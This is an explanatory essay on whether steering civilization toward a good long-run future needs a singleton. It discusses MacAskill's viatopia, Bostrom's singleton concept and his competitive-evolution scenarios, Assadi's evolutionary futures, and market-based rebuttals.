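# Does steering toward a good long-run future require a singleton?

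## Steering toward a good future without fixing the destination

In writing about the long-run future, steering means deliberately moving civilization toward good outcomes by improving how it makes decisions, without settling in advance what the final outcome should be. The idea has drawn attention because several large companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans across all domains. When the first such systems exist and people are still deciding how to use them, someone will have to make choices that may be very hard to reverse, such as who owns the resources of space. Because nobody has a trustworthy account of what an ideal future looks like, some philosophers have proposed the more modest aim of using the first systems to get society into a condition from which it can find its own way to a good future.

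### Viatopia

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls that condition a viatopia, which means roughly "by way of this place". In *Viatopia* (2026), he describes it as an intermediate state of society that is already on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know that higher ground would let them survey the terrain.

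He gives a more exact definition in a footnote to the version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. So a society with a 56% chance of a future nine-tenths as good as the best, and nothing of value otherwise, would just qualify. A society certain to end up exactly half as good as the best would also qualify, though few people would describe it as on track for a near-best future. An outcome here is the whole history of a society, so the definition allows for the view that seizing power spoils the outcome even if the dictator then rules benevolently.

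Viatopia is a demanding goal by MacAskill's own estimates. In *Better Futures* (2025), he put humanity's chance of surviving the century above 80%, but expected its future, if it survives, to be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. The expected future from a viatopia would be at least five times as good as that.

MacAskill contrasts the idea with two rivals. The first, utopianism, is to work out an ideal end-state and aim for it. Past generations have repeatedly described perfect societies that their descendants found repellent, and he sees no reason to think the present generation would do better. The second, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time without an overall vision. MacAskill has some sympathy for this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many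 huge problems arrive together. For example, it offers no way to decide whether AI development should speed up to cure diseases sooner or slow down to allow more time for wisdom and security.

In a February 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia is a vacuous goal, since it amounts to saying that to reach a good future, we should first reach a place from which good futures are likely. MacAskill conceded that viatopia is a framework for organising thought, but argued that it changes the advice. A utopian might build a favourite moral theory into an AI and hand over control, and a protopian might race for cures. Someone aiming at viatopia would accept later cures in exchange for a lower risk of lock-in, where bad values or institutions become practically impossible to change. David Mathers raised a harder objection in the comments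 on MacAskill's post, asking why people should be any better at describing viatopia if they are bad at describing utopia.

The best available answer is that people can often agree on useful means while disagreeing about ends, and MacAskill offers a list of such means. He borrows the approach from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. The societal version includes material abundance, scientific and technological capability, gains from trade, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to coordinate to avoid war and other negative-sum competition (contests in which the losers lose more than the winners gain). For steering itself, MacAskill adds that society should keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values, structure deliberation so that better arguments win over time, and design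 decision procedures that let people achieve what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

Avoiding negative-sum competition and keeping the arrangements stable differ from most of the other items because a country can't secure them alone. It can accumulate knowledge or teach its citizens to reflect largely by its own efforts, but it can't end an arms race that way, and it can't guarantee that a foreign power won't overturn its arrangements. MacAskill's essay leaves open who must provide these two things. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he lists the distribution of power among the questions still to settle, but he leans toward spreading it widely, mostly because he thinks any single ruler would probably hold the wrong moral view and be unlikely to correct it.

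Simon, a commenter on the post, thought a good future could emerge largely from trade, provided there was more than one superintelligence and governments taxed harmful side effects. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked with MacAskill on these questions, replied that the theorems of welfare economics establish much less than Simon supposed. A market outcome can be economically efficient while one person thrives and eight billion are miserable, and making it a good outcome may require an enormous transfer of wealth. Simon agreed that redistribution mattered. But either way, the scheme depends on governments strong enough to tax and break up the owners of superintelligence, and no government has that power over rival states.

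### Indirect normativity and the long reflection

Viatopia draws on two older ideas. The first is indirect normativity. Paul Christiano published a formal version in 2012, and Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom was worried about a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Such a system would shape the future by the values its makers had installed, and its makers may not know what they truly want or what is right. He proposed specifying the values indirectly. The makers would describe a way of finding the right goals and leave part of the thinking to the superintelligence, which would be better at it.

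The case for leaving the destination open rests largely on history. Bostrom observes that the moral beliefs of every past age look badly deficient now, so present ones very likely contain grave mistakes too. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, imagines ancient Greeks who build a general AI. If they install their own values, later generations will have to live under them. Telling the machine to compute "what's right" doesn't help either, because a program needs a question it can actually compute. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI would do what humanity would wish if it knew more and thought faster.

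The long reflection leaves more of the thinking to people. It is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what a flourishing future would be before committing to one. MacAskill discussed it in a 2018 interview, according to the Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection*, and it became widely known through Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage that opens a later essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord describes humanity first securing its long-term potential against destruction, then taking its time to decide which future would best realise that potential.

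Writers disagree about how long the long reflection would need to last. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia among several, and warns in a footnote against assuming that it must be long, since superintelligence could do a vast amount of thinking in a few calendar years. However, Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), argues that AI can speed up learning but "it cannot speed up becoming".

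Both older ideas leave out the part of the problem that rivalry creates. Bostrom's superintelligence has already outrun its competitors, so none of them can push it off course while it works out what people want. Ord's humanity is already safe, including from the dangers rivals pose, before it begins to reflect.

### What early superintelligence could contribute

The most modest way AI could help is by giving advice. In *How to make the future better*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill suggests giving superintelligent advisers to citizens at large, so that people know how to keep power democratically distributed when their labour no longer gives them leverage. The same systems could forecast where an arms race was likely to lead. A government that had such a forecast, and could check the system's forecasting record, would have better reasons to stop than past governments had.

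Research on values is more doubtful. A superintelligence could examine far more moral arguments than any university, but people would still have to recognise the good ones. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, objected in a comment on MacAskill's post that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most lack the capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI seems likely to make matters worse or not improve them enough. He thinks the plan needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, an account of how to do philosophy correctly that convinces everyone. If he is right, better advisers won't be enough to find a direction.

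In dealings with other powers, AI negotiators could find bargains that humans miss. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagines a deal between people who care mainly about what is near them in space and time and people who want as many happy lives as possible. The first group would keep what is nearby, the second would take the distant star systems, and each might get 99.99% of what it wanted. AI could also help each side verify what the other is doing, which matters because some promises are much harder to check than others. MacAskill notes that it is easier to monitor how many AI chips a country has than to find out whether it is using them to train a new model. For enforcement, countries that built a superintelligence together could write into its constitution that it must not help anyone stage a coup in any of them.

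But MacAskill doubts that better AI solves coordination by itself. He and his colleagues studied cases in which many parties would each willingly contribute to a shared moral good if the others did too. Each party still gains by backing out at the last moment, however clever the negotiators are. A party might even change its own preferences beforehand so that it no longer cares about the good and has no reason to contribute.

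### Three tasks

Steering involves finding a direction, acting on it, and keeping to it under pressure. The number of independent powers in the world affects all three, but not equally.

Finding a direction mostly takes inquiry. Several powers may do this better than one, because they can learn from each other's findings, and if one blunders, the others can still do better. MacAskill suspects that a supreme ruler would deliberate poorly without people to push back.

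Acting on a direction takes will and resources. MacAskill thinks the most likely failure is that people accept a moral argument and then do nothing about it, as many do with the arguments for vegetarianism. A power can fail in this way even if it has no rivals. Where there are several powers, each can do a good deal within its own borders whether or not the others join in.

When a delay requires restraint from everyone and collapses as soon as one power breaks it, the outcome depends on the least reliable power. If each power independently has a 95% chance of holding out for the whole period, the delay survives with probability 95% under a lone power, 90% under two, and about 60% under ten. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and it could make these estimates too high or too low. A power that fears a rival is about to break the delay has a reason to break it first, while the threat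 of retaliation may deter all of them. A lone power can also abandon the delay, through a coup or a change of mind. But each extra power adds another way for the delay to fail, even if all the others hold out. The disagreement between MacAskill and Torges over the length of the wait matters in practice because a year of reflection exposes the powers to much less temptation than fifty years.

### Two blocs and a fifty-year delay

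Imagine two rival blocs of about equal strength, each with its own superintelligence, and no authority above them. Both would like to delay settling space by fifty years to reflect on what settling it is for. But whichever bloc starts early gains territory that the other is unlikely to take from it.

MacAskill has proposed a similar delay. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests banning settlement beyond the solar system until 2100 because he thinks humanity isn't yet ready to decide how to govern or divide space. He calls this kind of rule "lock-out", meaning a firm commitment intended to keep later choices open. He also thinks it reasonably likely that the first to leave would keep a lasting advantage, because those who left later could not overtake them.

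The size of the advantage depends on how fast the settlers' machinery grows. If self-copying machines double in number every month, a bloc that starts a year early has 4,096 times its initial stock by the time its rival begins. In a podcast for Forethought in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed other sources of a lead within the solar system, including scarce orbital slots and material already in space. A commenter on the Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubted that space adds much to the contest, guessing that growth on Earth alone could be fast enough to give one actor a decisive advantage. If so, a ban on settlement would not affect the main race, but the example does not include that possibility.

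As a rough illustration, suppose each bloc gets 10 if both wait, 4 if both race, and 0 if it waits while the other goes first. If going first while the other waits is worth 8, neither bloc gains by going first when the other waits, but each will wait only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If going first is worth 12, each bloc does better by going first whatever the other does, even if it fully trusts the other to wait.

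Which case applies depends on what the blocs want from space. Eric Drexler argues that AI would create such abundance that most people should care far more about whether it arrives than about enlarging their share. Blocs that agreed would be closer to the first case, while a bloc that valued each additional star system as much as the last would be closer to the second.

Can two such blocs keep to a delay that both want without any authority above them? Or does steering require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level?

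## What a singleton is, and the argument that steering needs one

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether internal or external, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member.

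An agency like this would solve the problem facing the two blocs that want to delay settling space for fifty years. It could refuse to allocate territory beyond the solar system until the fifty years were up, and it could stop a bloc that tried to launch early. Both blocs would still exist, but the agency would have the final say.

### Bostrom's examples

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine would be one if nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also mentions a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he had already listed a stable alliance of leading powers. To be stable, the alliance would need to have no outside competitors and to regulate its internal affairs so that nobody inside it could overturn its constitution.

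A singleton can have nobody in charge. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense, and therefore as a singleton. It is less clear that this arrangement could prevent threats, because shared values alone don't guarantee that the others could notice a newcomer with different values and act together to stop it.

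A self-enforcing moral code handles newcomers better. Its followers give each other preferential treatment, such as better terms of trade. Suppose an agent loses 2 units of benefit by following the code and would gain 10 if everyone in the world gave it preferential treatment. The agent is better off joining once more than a fifth of the world has joined. The rest will then join out of self-interest, provided that followers can tell who is really complying. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

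A singleton doesn't have to manage daily life. It could contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise stay almost undetectable.

According to Bostrom, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. He has in mind arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, the use of a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess everyone else, and evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the term, gives an even looser test, under which humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

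### World governments, hegemons and unused advantages

A world government is one kind of singleton. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state to define a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force across all of human civilization. Other writers use the term more broadly. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, groups supporters of a formal world state with supporters of much looser "global governance". Some people think a world government already exists or is emerging from economic globalization, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. No world government exists in Weber's sense, because no global institution can use force against any state that defies it.

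A hegemon is a state that is stronger than any other and usually gets its way. It is a singleton only if it can also keep others from growing into rivals. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and it gave Britain a leading diplomatic and military position. But Britain couldn't stop Germany and the United States from overtaking it.

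A decisive strategic advantage is harder to separate from a singleton. The Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. A state with enough nuclear weapons to ruin every other country might still be unable to govern those countries. If an actor could dominate the world but let its rivals develop freely, they might catch up, and it would then lose the power to prevent threats. If it used its lead to stop them from catching up, it would be a singleton even if it interfered with nothing else.

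An actor might leave such an advantage unused out of caution. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article about Bostrom's views, notes that people rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI might not be as cautious.

### Four hard cases

Bostrom's definition is easy to apply to a world dictatorship but harder to apply to treaties and loose federations. The table compares four cases against the two powers in the definition.

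| Case | Power to prevent threats to its supremacy | Control over major features of its domain | Singleton on Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with its inspectors | No. The inspectors' agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but cannot use force | No. The treaty concerns nuclear technology and leaves taxes and territory to states | No |
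| The United States under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789), scaled up to the whole world | Doubtful. The member states keep forces of their own | Partial. The central body makes some common decisions but cannot levy taxes | Borderline, and probably not |
| A treaty between two powers, enforced by an AI that they built together | Yes, if neither power can subvert the AI and no third power can challenge it | Yes, if the treaty covers enough, including territory | Yes, if both conditions hold |
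| A government of the whole Earth, with independent space colonies in reach | No. The colonies could become rivals | Only on Earth | No |

Assadi says that if global institutions ever become able to enforce their decisions directly, they will have become a world government. This doesn't seem to follow, because a body can enforce one rule without controlling the major features of its domain. For example, nuclear inspectors with an army strong enough to destroy any illegal bomb factory would have far more power than present inspectors do, but states could still compete in everything except nuclear weapons.

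Assadi can't tell whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, and so can't say whether a similar worldwide confederation would be a world government or strong coordination among independent states. On Bostrom's definition, the label matters less than whether the confederation could hold its members to common decisions. A central body that has to ask its members for money would struggle to hold a member to a decision that badly hurt its interests.

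The treaty with an AI enforcer matters most for the two blocs. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) suggests that people could create new AI systems and jointly give them the power to carry out agreements. If such a system could stop either bloc from launching early and stop both from dismantling it, the blocs would have made something close to a singleton without merging or surrendering. But if the treaty only banned early launches, one bloc might still win by competing on Earth, so the treaty would have to cover any form of competition that could let one bloc escape it.

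The space colonies matter because the definition depends on who can affect whom. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to interact. A government of the whole Earth could therefore be a singleton for centuries and then stop being one when a colony on Mars became independent. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay large-scale settlement until it knew how to give all colonists and their descendants a lasting desire to obey its basic laws.

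### The broad reading and the narrow reading

Some of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have one state, person or AI in charge, as in a world republic, a dictatorship or a world run by a superintelligent machine. Others, such as a stable alliance, a moral code or a set of shared values, are arrangements among many parties. Many people take the word to mean only the first kind. For example, the GreaterWrong essay *Singleton* has the subtitle "the risks and benefits of one world governments".

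A narrow singleton is a world with one state, firm or AI in charge. A broad singleton is any arrangement that meets Bostrom's definition, which includes every narrow singleton and also self-enforcing agreements among independent parties.

On the broad reading, the claim that steering needs a singleton is close to the claim that steering needs effective global coordination, which few people who worry about arms races would deny. The claim could even become empty, because someone could call any successful cooperation between independent actors a singleton and count it as confirmation. This problem doesn't arise if a singleton must have both of the powers in Bostrom's definition. A truce that either side could end at will would not qualify, and neither would a treaty on a single weapon. The broad claim would therefore be false if such limited agreements were enough for steering, or if each actor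 could safely go its own way without any agreement.

The narrow claim is much stronger, and people dispute it. If it is true, the two blocs cannot keep their fifty-year delay by treaty. One must absorb the other, or a government or machine must rule both. The broad claim is a reason to help one government or company take control of the world only if every broad singleton that leaves several parties in charge is impossible or would fail. Someone who accepts the broad claim because it sounds like common sense could easily overlook that condition.

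### The argument

The core of the argument comes from Bostrom's 2004 paper, and Assadi's paper supplies the alternatives that it has to rule out. It has four premises:

1. A power that gives up competitive strength for other ends loses ground to powers that don't, and the loss builds up.
2. Pursuing good aims requires giving up some competitive strength.
3. Independent powers cannot reliably bind one another.
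4. No power can safely keep its own course while ignoring the rest.

So only a singleton can keep civilization on a chosen path.

Suppose two blocs start with equal wealth. One grows by 3% a year, while the other devotes more of its resources to leisure and reflection and grows by 2%. After a century the slower bloc has 27% of their combined wealth, and after five centuries it has less than 1%. Bostrom similarly expects single-minded rivals to outperform a local power that subsidises ways of life it values when doing so lowers its productivity. But after a century the slower bloc is also about seven times richer than it was at the start. Its shrinking share hurts it only if the faster bloc can use its extra strength to coerce it, or to take things that both want, such as unclaimed star systems.

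The premise that good aims put a power at a competitive disadvantage has to hold only for some important aims, and waiting fifty years before settling space looks like one of them. Other good aims, such as educating citizens or curing their diseases, usually make a government stronger. The size of the disadvantage affects how long a power could pursue such aims before it fell too far behind.

A power whose aim requires sacrifices could try to get its rivals to make the same sacrifices, so that none of them gains on the others. This requires a promise that everyone can rely on. Companies can make such promises because courts enforce their contracts, but Assadi points out that there is currently no way to extract a binding commitment from a sovereign state. The power could instead try to make falling behind harmless. If its territory were far easier to defend than to conquer, it could keep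 pursuing its aim while its rivals outgrew it. Premises 3 and 4 rule out these two options. If either premise is false, a power may be able to keep making the sacrifices its aim requires without anyone ruling the world.

Assadi treats the same possibilities as three separate ways to avoid an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The three are a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them. Anyone who agrees that it would then be inevitable can work out a minimum probability for it:

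P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If the three probabilities on the right are 80%, 60% and 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 24%, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to prevent such a future.

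Only the narrow conclusion needs premise 3. If independent powers bound one another thoroughly enough, they would refute premise 3, but they would also create a broad singleton, so their success wouldn't refute the broad conclusion. It would undermine the narrow conclusion, because a binding agreement would make a single ruler unnecessary. A defender of the narrow conclusion must also argue that values won't converge far enough or soon enough, since powers whose values had converged might hold to a common course without binding one another.

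The broad conclusion also has a gap, because several limited agreements might be enough. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D describe a world in which people have become able to choose their long-run direction. They don't think this would require a single chooser. People with diverse preferences could foresee disruptive developments and agree to prevent them, while making most of their decisions separately. They also think a society could reach this point without solving all its internal coordination problems. If they are right, steering may need only reliable cooperation on the few matters that could ruin the long-run future, which is less than Bostrom's definition requires.

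### Necessary, but not sufficient

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that steering requires a singleton, not that a singleton would steer well or at all. As Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D note, a singleton need not have any preferences about the long run, and one without them might slowly let its control slip away. A singleton that did care might still choose badly. Assadi stresses that choosing the future takes a great deal of knowledge about where different courses lead, and a singleton wouldn't gain that knowledge just by having no rivals. Of the three tasks of steering, a singleton would mainly help with keeping to a direction.

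A singleton would also have to last. Assadi observes that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have governed for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life. A commenter on *The Choice Transition* doubted that any steering body could control competition permanently, because it would have to do so along every dimension, including inside its own decision-making. People learn by trying things out and keeping what works, and they would still do so without rival states. The commenter worried that this process could let blind competition back in.

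Even if steering requires a singleton, trying to create one could be too dangerous. Bostrom treats what to promote now as a separate question from whether a singleton is necessary, and warns that creating one could make it more likely that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, uncontrolled competition leads to a future worth 10, a good singleton leads to one worth 60, and a bad singleton leads to one worth 0. Then trying to create a singleton is worthwhile if the chance of getting a good one is above about 17%. If a bad singleton means a lasting tyranny worth −50, the chance has to be above about 55%. Someone could accept all four premises and still think the chance is too low.

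## How competition can undo a chosen course

The argument that steering needs a singleton starts from the premise that a power that sacrifices competitive strength keeps losing ground to its rivals. Bostrom defended a version of this argument in his 2004 paper on human evolution. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that because evolution has so far produced minds, science and prosperity, it will probably keep producing good things.

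Bostrom thought this record might owe a lot to luck. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would live on the remaining planets and would still look back on a long history of progress. And even if progress up to now was nearly inevitable, new technology could change which traits help a mind or a society to spread. He saw no strong reason either to expect evolution to take a bad turn or to rule it out, and he described two ways it could happen.

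### Outsourced minds and endless work

In the first scenario, people scan their brains and run copies of their minds, called uploads, on computers. Engineers later learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs its accounts done can hire an arithmetic module and drop its own. Later it hires a language module, and eventually one that makes its decisions. Uploads that do everything themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The end result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom worries that nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth, though he would not mind if conscious machines replaced biological humans.

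This depends on engineering facts that nobody knows yet. If modules work well together only when engineers tailor them to each other, the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that possibility but wouldn't count on it, because human minds may be the best design only given that human brains cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with each other.

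In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Humour, games, love, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But in a future economy, the most successful workers might be those who did nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Competition might preserve art, but it is risky to assume that it would. Evolution has never got rid of apparently useless pursuits. People dance and write poetry, and peacocks grow enormous tails. Biologists explain many such displays as signals that are hard to fake, and future minds might need signals too. Bostrom has three doubts about relying on this need to preserve art. Much display in nature serves sexual reproduction, which uploads would not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities more efficiently than any display could.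 And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their wealth in public.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interest in such pursuits. More efficient rivals could take these agents' resources until they died out, which is how one species usually displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents could keep their numbers while their rivals multiplied, and hold an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Bostrom doubts that they could protect their property forever. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because their rivals would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

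A shrinking share of resources is a serious problem for steering as MacAskill describes it. A civilization that pursued good ends with only 1% of the resources within reach would probably fall far short of a viatopia, unless the other 99% could have added very little. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist may not see the shrinking share as a serious problem, since a safe and very rich minority has lost nothing it had.

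### Changing what competition rewards

One way to prevent such futures is to stop the harmful variants from arising. Software can check its copies for errors, so random mutation need not be a problem. But new kinds of agent could still emerge as minds learned, added abilities or combined modules in unexpected ways. Preventing this might require a completely static society with a ban on experiment, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. Such a ban would also come too late. He is confident that some people alive today would, if uploaded, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up leisure to get ahead.

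The more promising remedy is to change what competition rewards. Laws and institutions already help determine which ways of life succeed. A government could ban outsourcing, but it would lose the output of the tasks that specialist modules do best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, at rates that let those minds thrive while outsourcing continues where it is most useful. The government wouldn't have to eliminate every other kind of agent. For example, robots without consciousness might own property and still enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents had more resources in total, despite holding a smaller share.

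In his comment on MacAskill's post, Simon similarly proposed keeping many types of civilization in existence and designing the selection among them so that those with the highest welfare do best. He didn't say who would run such a scheme.

Bostrom argues that steering toward a good long-run future requires a singleton. If a single country adopted his taxes and subsidies, its total output would fall, and countries without them would grow faster. The policy would stop single-minded minds from winning inside the country, but selection between countries would then favor single-minded countries. A singleton has no competitors, so its policy could not put it at a disadvantage.

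The policy could also collapse long before a rival overran the country. A government that foresaw its own decline might cut the subsidies early to keep up. Successive governments could then decide that they could no longer afford what they cared about, without any conquest or extinction taking place.

Bostrom considers one way some eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning a singleton. If minds could verifiably bind themselves to an alliance forever, some eudaemonic agents might join the side that eventually won a general war, and their allies could never turn on them. He regards the resulting alliance as a kind of singleton, reached by a destructive and dangerous route.

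### How quickly a lead disappears

A simple calculation illustrates how fast this could happen. Divide the world's resources between a slower group and a faster group whose growth rate is higher by a constant gap, d. The odds of the slower group's share, meaning its share divided by the other group's share, then fall exponentially:

odds after t years = odds at the start × exp(−d × t)

A group with 90% of all resources starts with odds of 9. Its share falls to 50% when the odds reach 1 and to 10% when they reach one-ninth. The table shows how long each fall takes for three gaps.

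| Gap in annual growth | Years to fall from 90% to 50% | Years to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
| 1 percentage point | about 220 | about 440 |
| 10 percentage points | about 22 | about 44 |

Only the difference between the two growth rates matters. A head start also protects the slower group for less time than one might expect. A faster-growing group that began with a millionth of all resources would hold half of them after about 1,400 years if its growth rate were one percentage point a year higher, or about 140 years if it were ten points higher. If its holdings doubled every month relative to everyone else's, it would need only 20 months.

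These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because the calculation assumes a constant gap. The slower group might copy its rival's methods and catch up, or accept slow growth only for a while. Suppose the slower of two equal blocs spends fifty years reflecting and then grows as fast as its rival. A one-point gap during those years would leave it with 38% of their combined resources, which may well be enough to protect itself, while a ten-point gap would leave it with less than 1%.

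The calculation also leaves out any agreement to slow down together or share the gains, and it puts no limit on growth. If the slower group grew 2% a year, it would be more than 6,000 times richer by the time its share had fallen from 90% to 10%, which may be physically impossible. Bostrom notes that even if people settled space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially, while a population of copies could grow exponentially. If the two groups' growth rates differed by one point and growth stopped after a century, the slower group would still have 77%, and it would keep that share as long as nobody could take its property. But if property were insecure, the end of growth could make things worse, because the faster group could then expand only by taking from others.

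### The spread of farming

Assadi argues that competition has already pushed humanity onto a course that few people would have chosen. Farming produces more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet according to the studies Assadi cites, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity as a whole.

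The spread of farming is Guive Assadi's main historical example of the process behind an evolutionary future. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied doesn't qualify, and neither does competition that someone has set up for a purpose, such as an election. The outcome doesn't have to be bad. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says farming may have been the better life. It would still have spread without anyone being able to decide whether it should.

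The farming case therefore supports the claim that a way of life can take over most of the world because it wins conflicts, whatever it does for the people who live it. It does not establish that the result was worse overall, and the hunter-gatherers of the time left no written account of what they would have preferred. Stone Age societies also had no means of coordinating across continents, so their failure to choose is weak evidence about societies that can.

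Assadi describes two ways competition could have permanent effects. If technology eventually stopped improving, the practices that were most competitive at that point might remain dominant indefinitely, because no new invention would displace them. Alternatively, competition could change what people or digital minds want, so that if they later found a way to end it, they would choose a future according to the values it had given them. In the interview, he says the agents in almost any future will probably find their world reasonable, so he asks what people would have chosen beforehand.

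### The case for markets

Many economists would say that competition under good rules has made people richer and freer. Simon gave a short version of this reply when he suggested that a good future could emerge largely from trade. Goldstein and Salib develop the idea at length in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), where they argue that markets and democracy remain the best institutions for the far future, even after people have settled space and AI has transformed the economy.

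Part of their case rests on two theorems of welfare economics. The first is that a competitive market without failures such as monopoly or pollution produces a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. So even a perfect superintelligent planner could not make everyone better off than such a market would. The second is that a market can reach any efficient outcome given the right initial distribution of wealth. A government could correct inequality through taxes and transfers, though Ord replied to Simon that the transfers might have to be enormous.

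Goldstein and Salib expect most market failures to ease. AI could make it cheaper to detect fraud, check quality and monitor promises, so people harmed by pollution could bargain directly with the polluter. Beings who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Early advantages also need not last. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had huge ones, but neither dominates its global market today.

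On this view, the two blocs may have little reason to delay settling space. Goldstein and Salib think that clear property rights tend to work best, even if whoever arrives first keeps what they find. They also worry that a long reflection would require a society to block even modest growth. At 3% growth a year, its economy would become roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, which is the kind of change it wanted to spend those years preparing for.

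Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that free markets would protect eudaemonic agents, and the case for markets answers them only in part.

Bostrom's first reason is that property rights may be imperfect. Powerful rivals might rob eudaemonic agents openly or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, the unclaimed resources of space would go to whoever got there first, and settlers with no aim except to spread would have an edge. Goldstein and Salib point out that democracies can break up firms that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil, but that took a government with authority over the company. They imagine a far future with layers of federation whose requirements become weaker as they cover more territory. The rules would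 then be weakest between the largest powers, where Bostrom's argument implies that strong rules are most needed.

Bostrom also expects values to drift. Some eudaemonic agents might change their minds, or have descendants who cared only about getting ahead. Unless at least as many agents moved in the other direction, the eudaemonic population would decline even if nobody stole from it. Goldstein and Salib think competition could sometimes improve values instead. People who want to avoid unwelcome moral arguments may have to cut themselves off from others, which puts them at a disadvantage. If open discussion favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, those who isolate themselves should fall behind.

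Goldstein and Salib add that markets can promote welfare even when everyone in them is selfish, so their case doesn't depend much on moral progress. However, "welfare" in the two theorems means that people get what they prefer. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this can differ from having pleasure, friendship or art, and that a permanent narrowing of values might be more worrying for anyone who thinks those are what matter. Bostrom's first scenario shows how large the difference could be, since a market in which unconscious modules traded computing power could be perfectly efficient and contain nobody who enjoyed anything.

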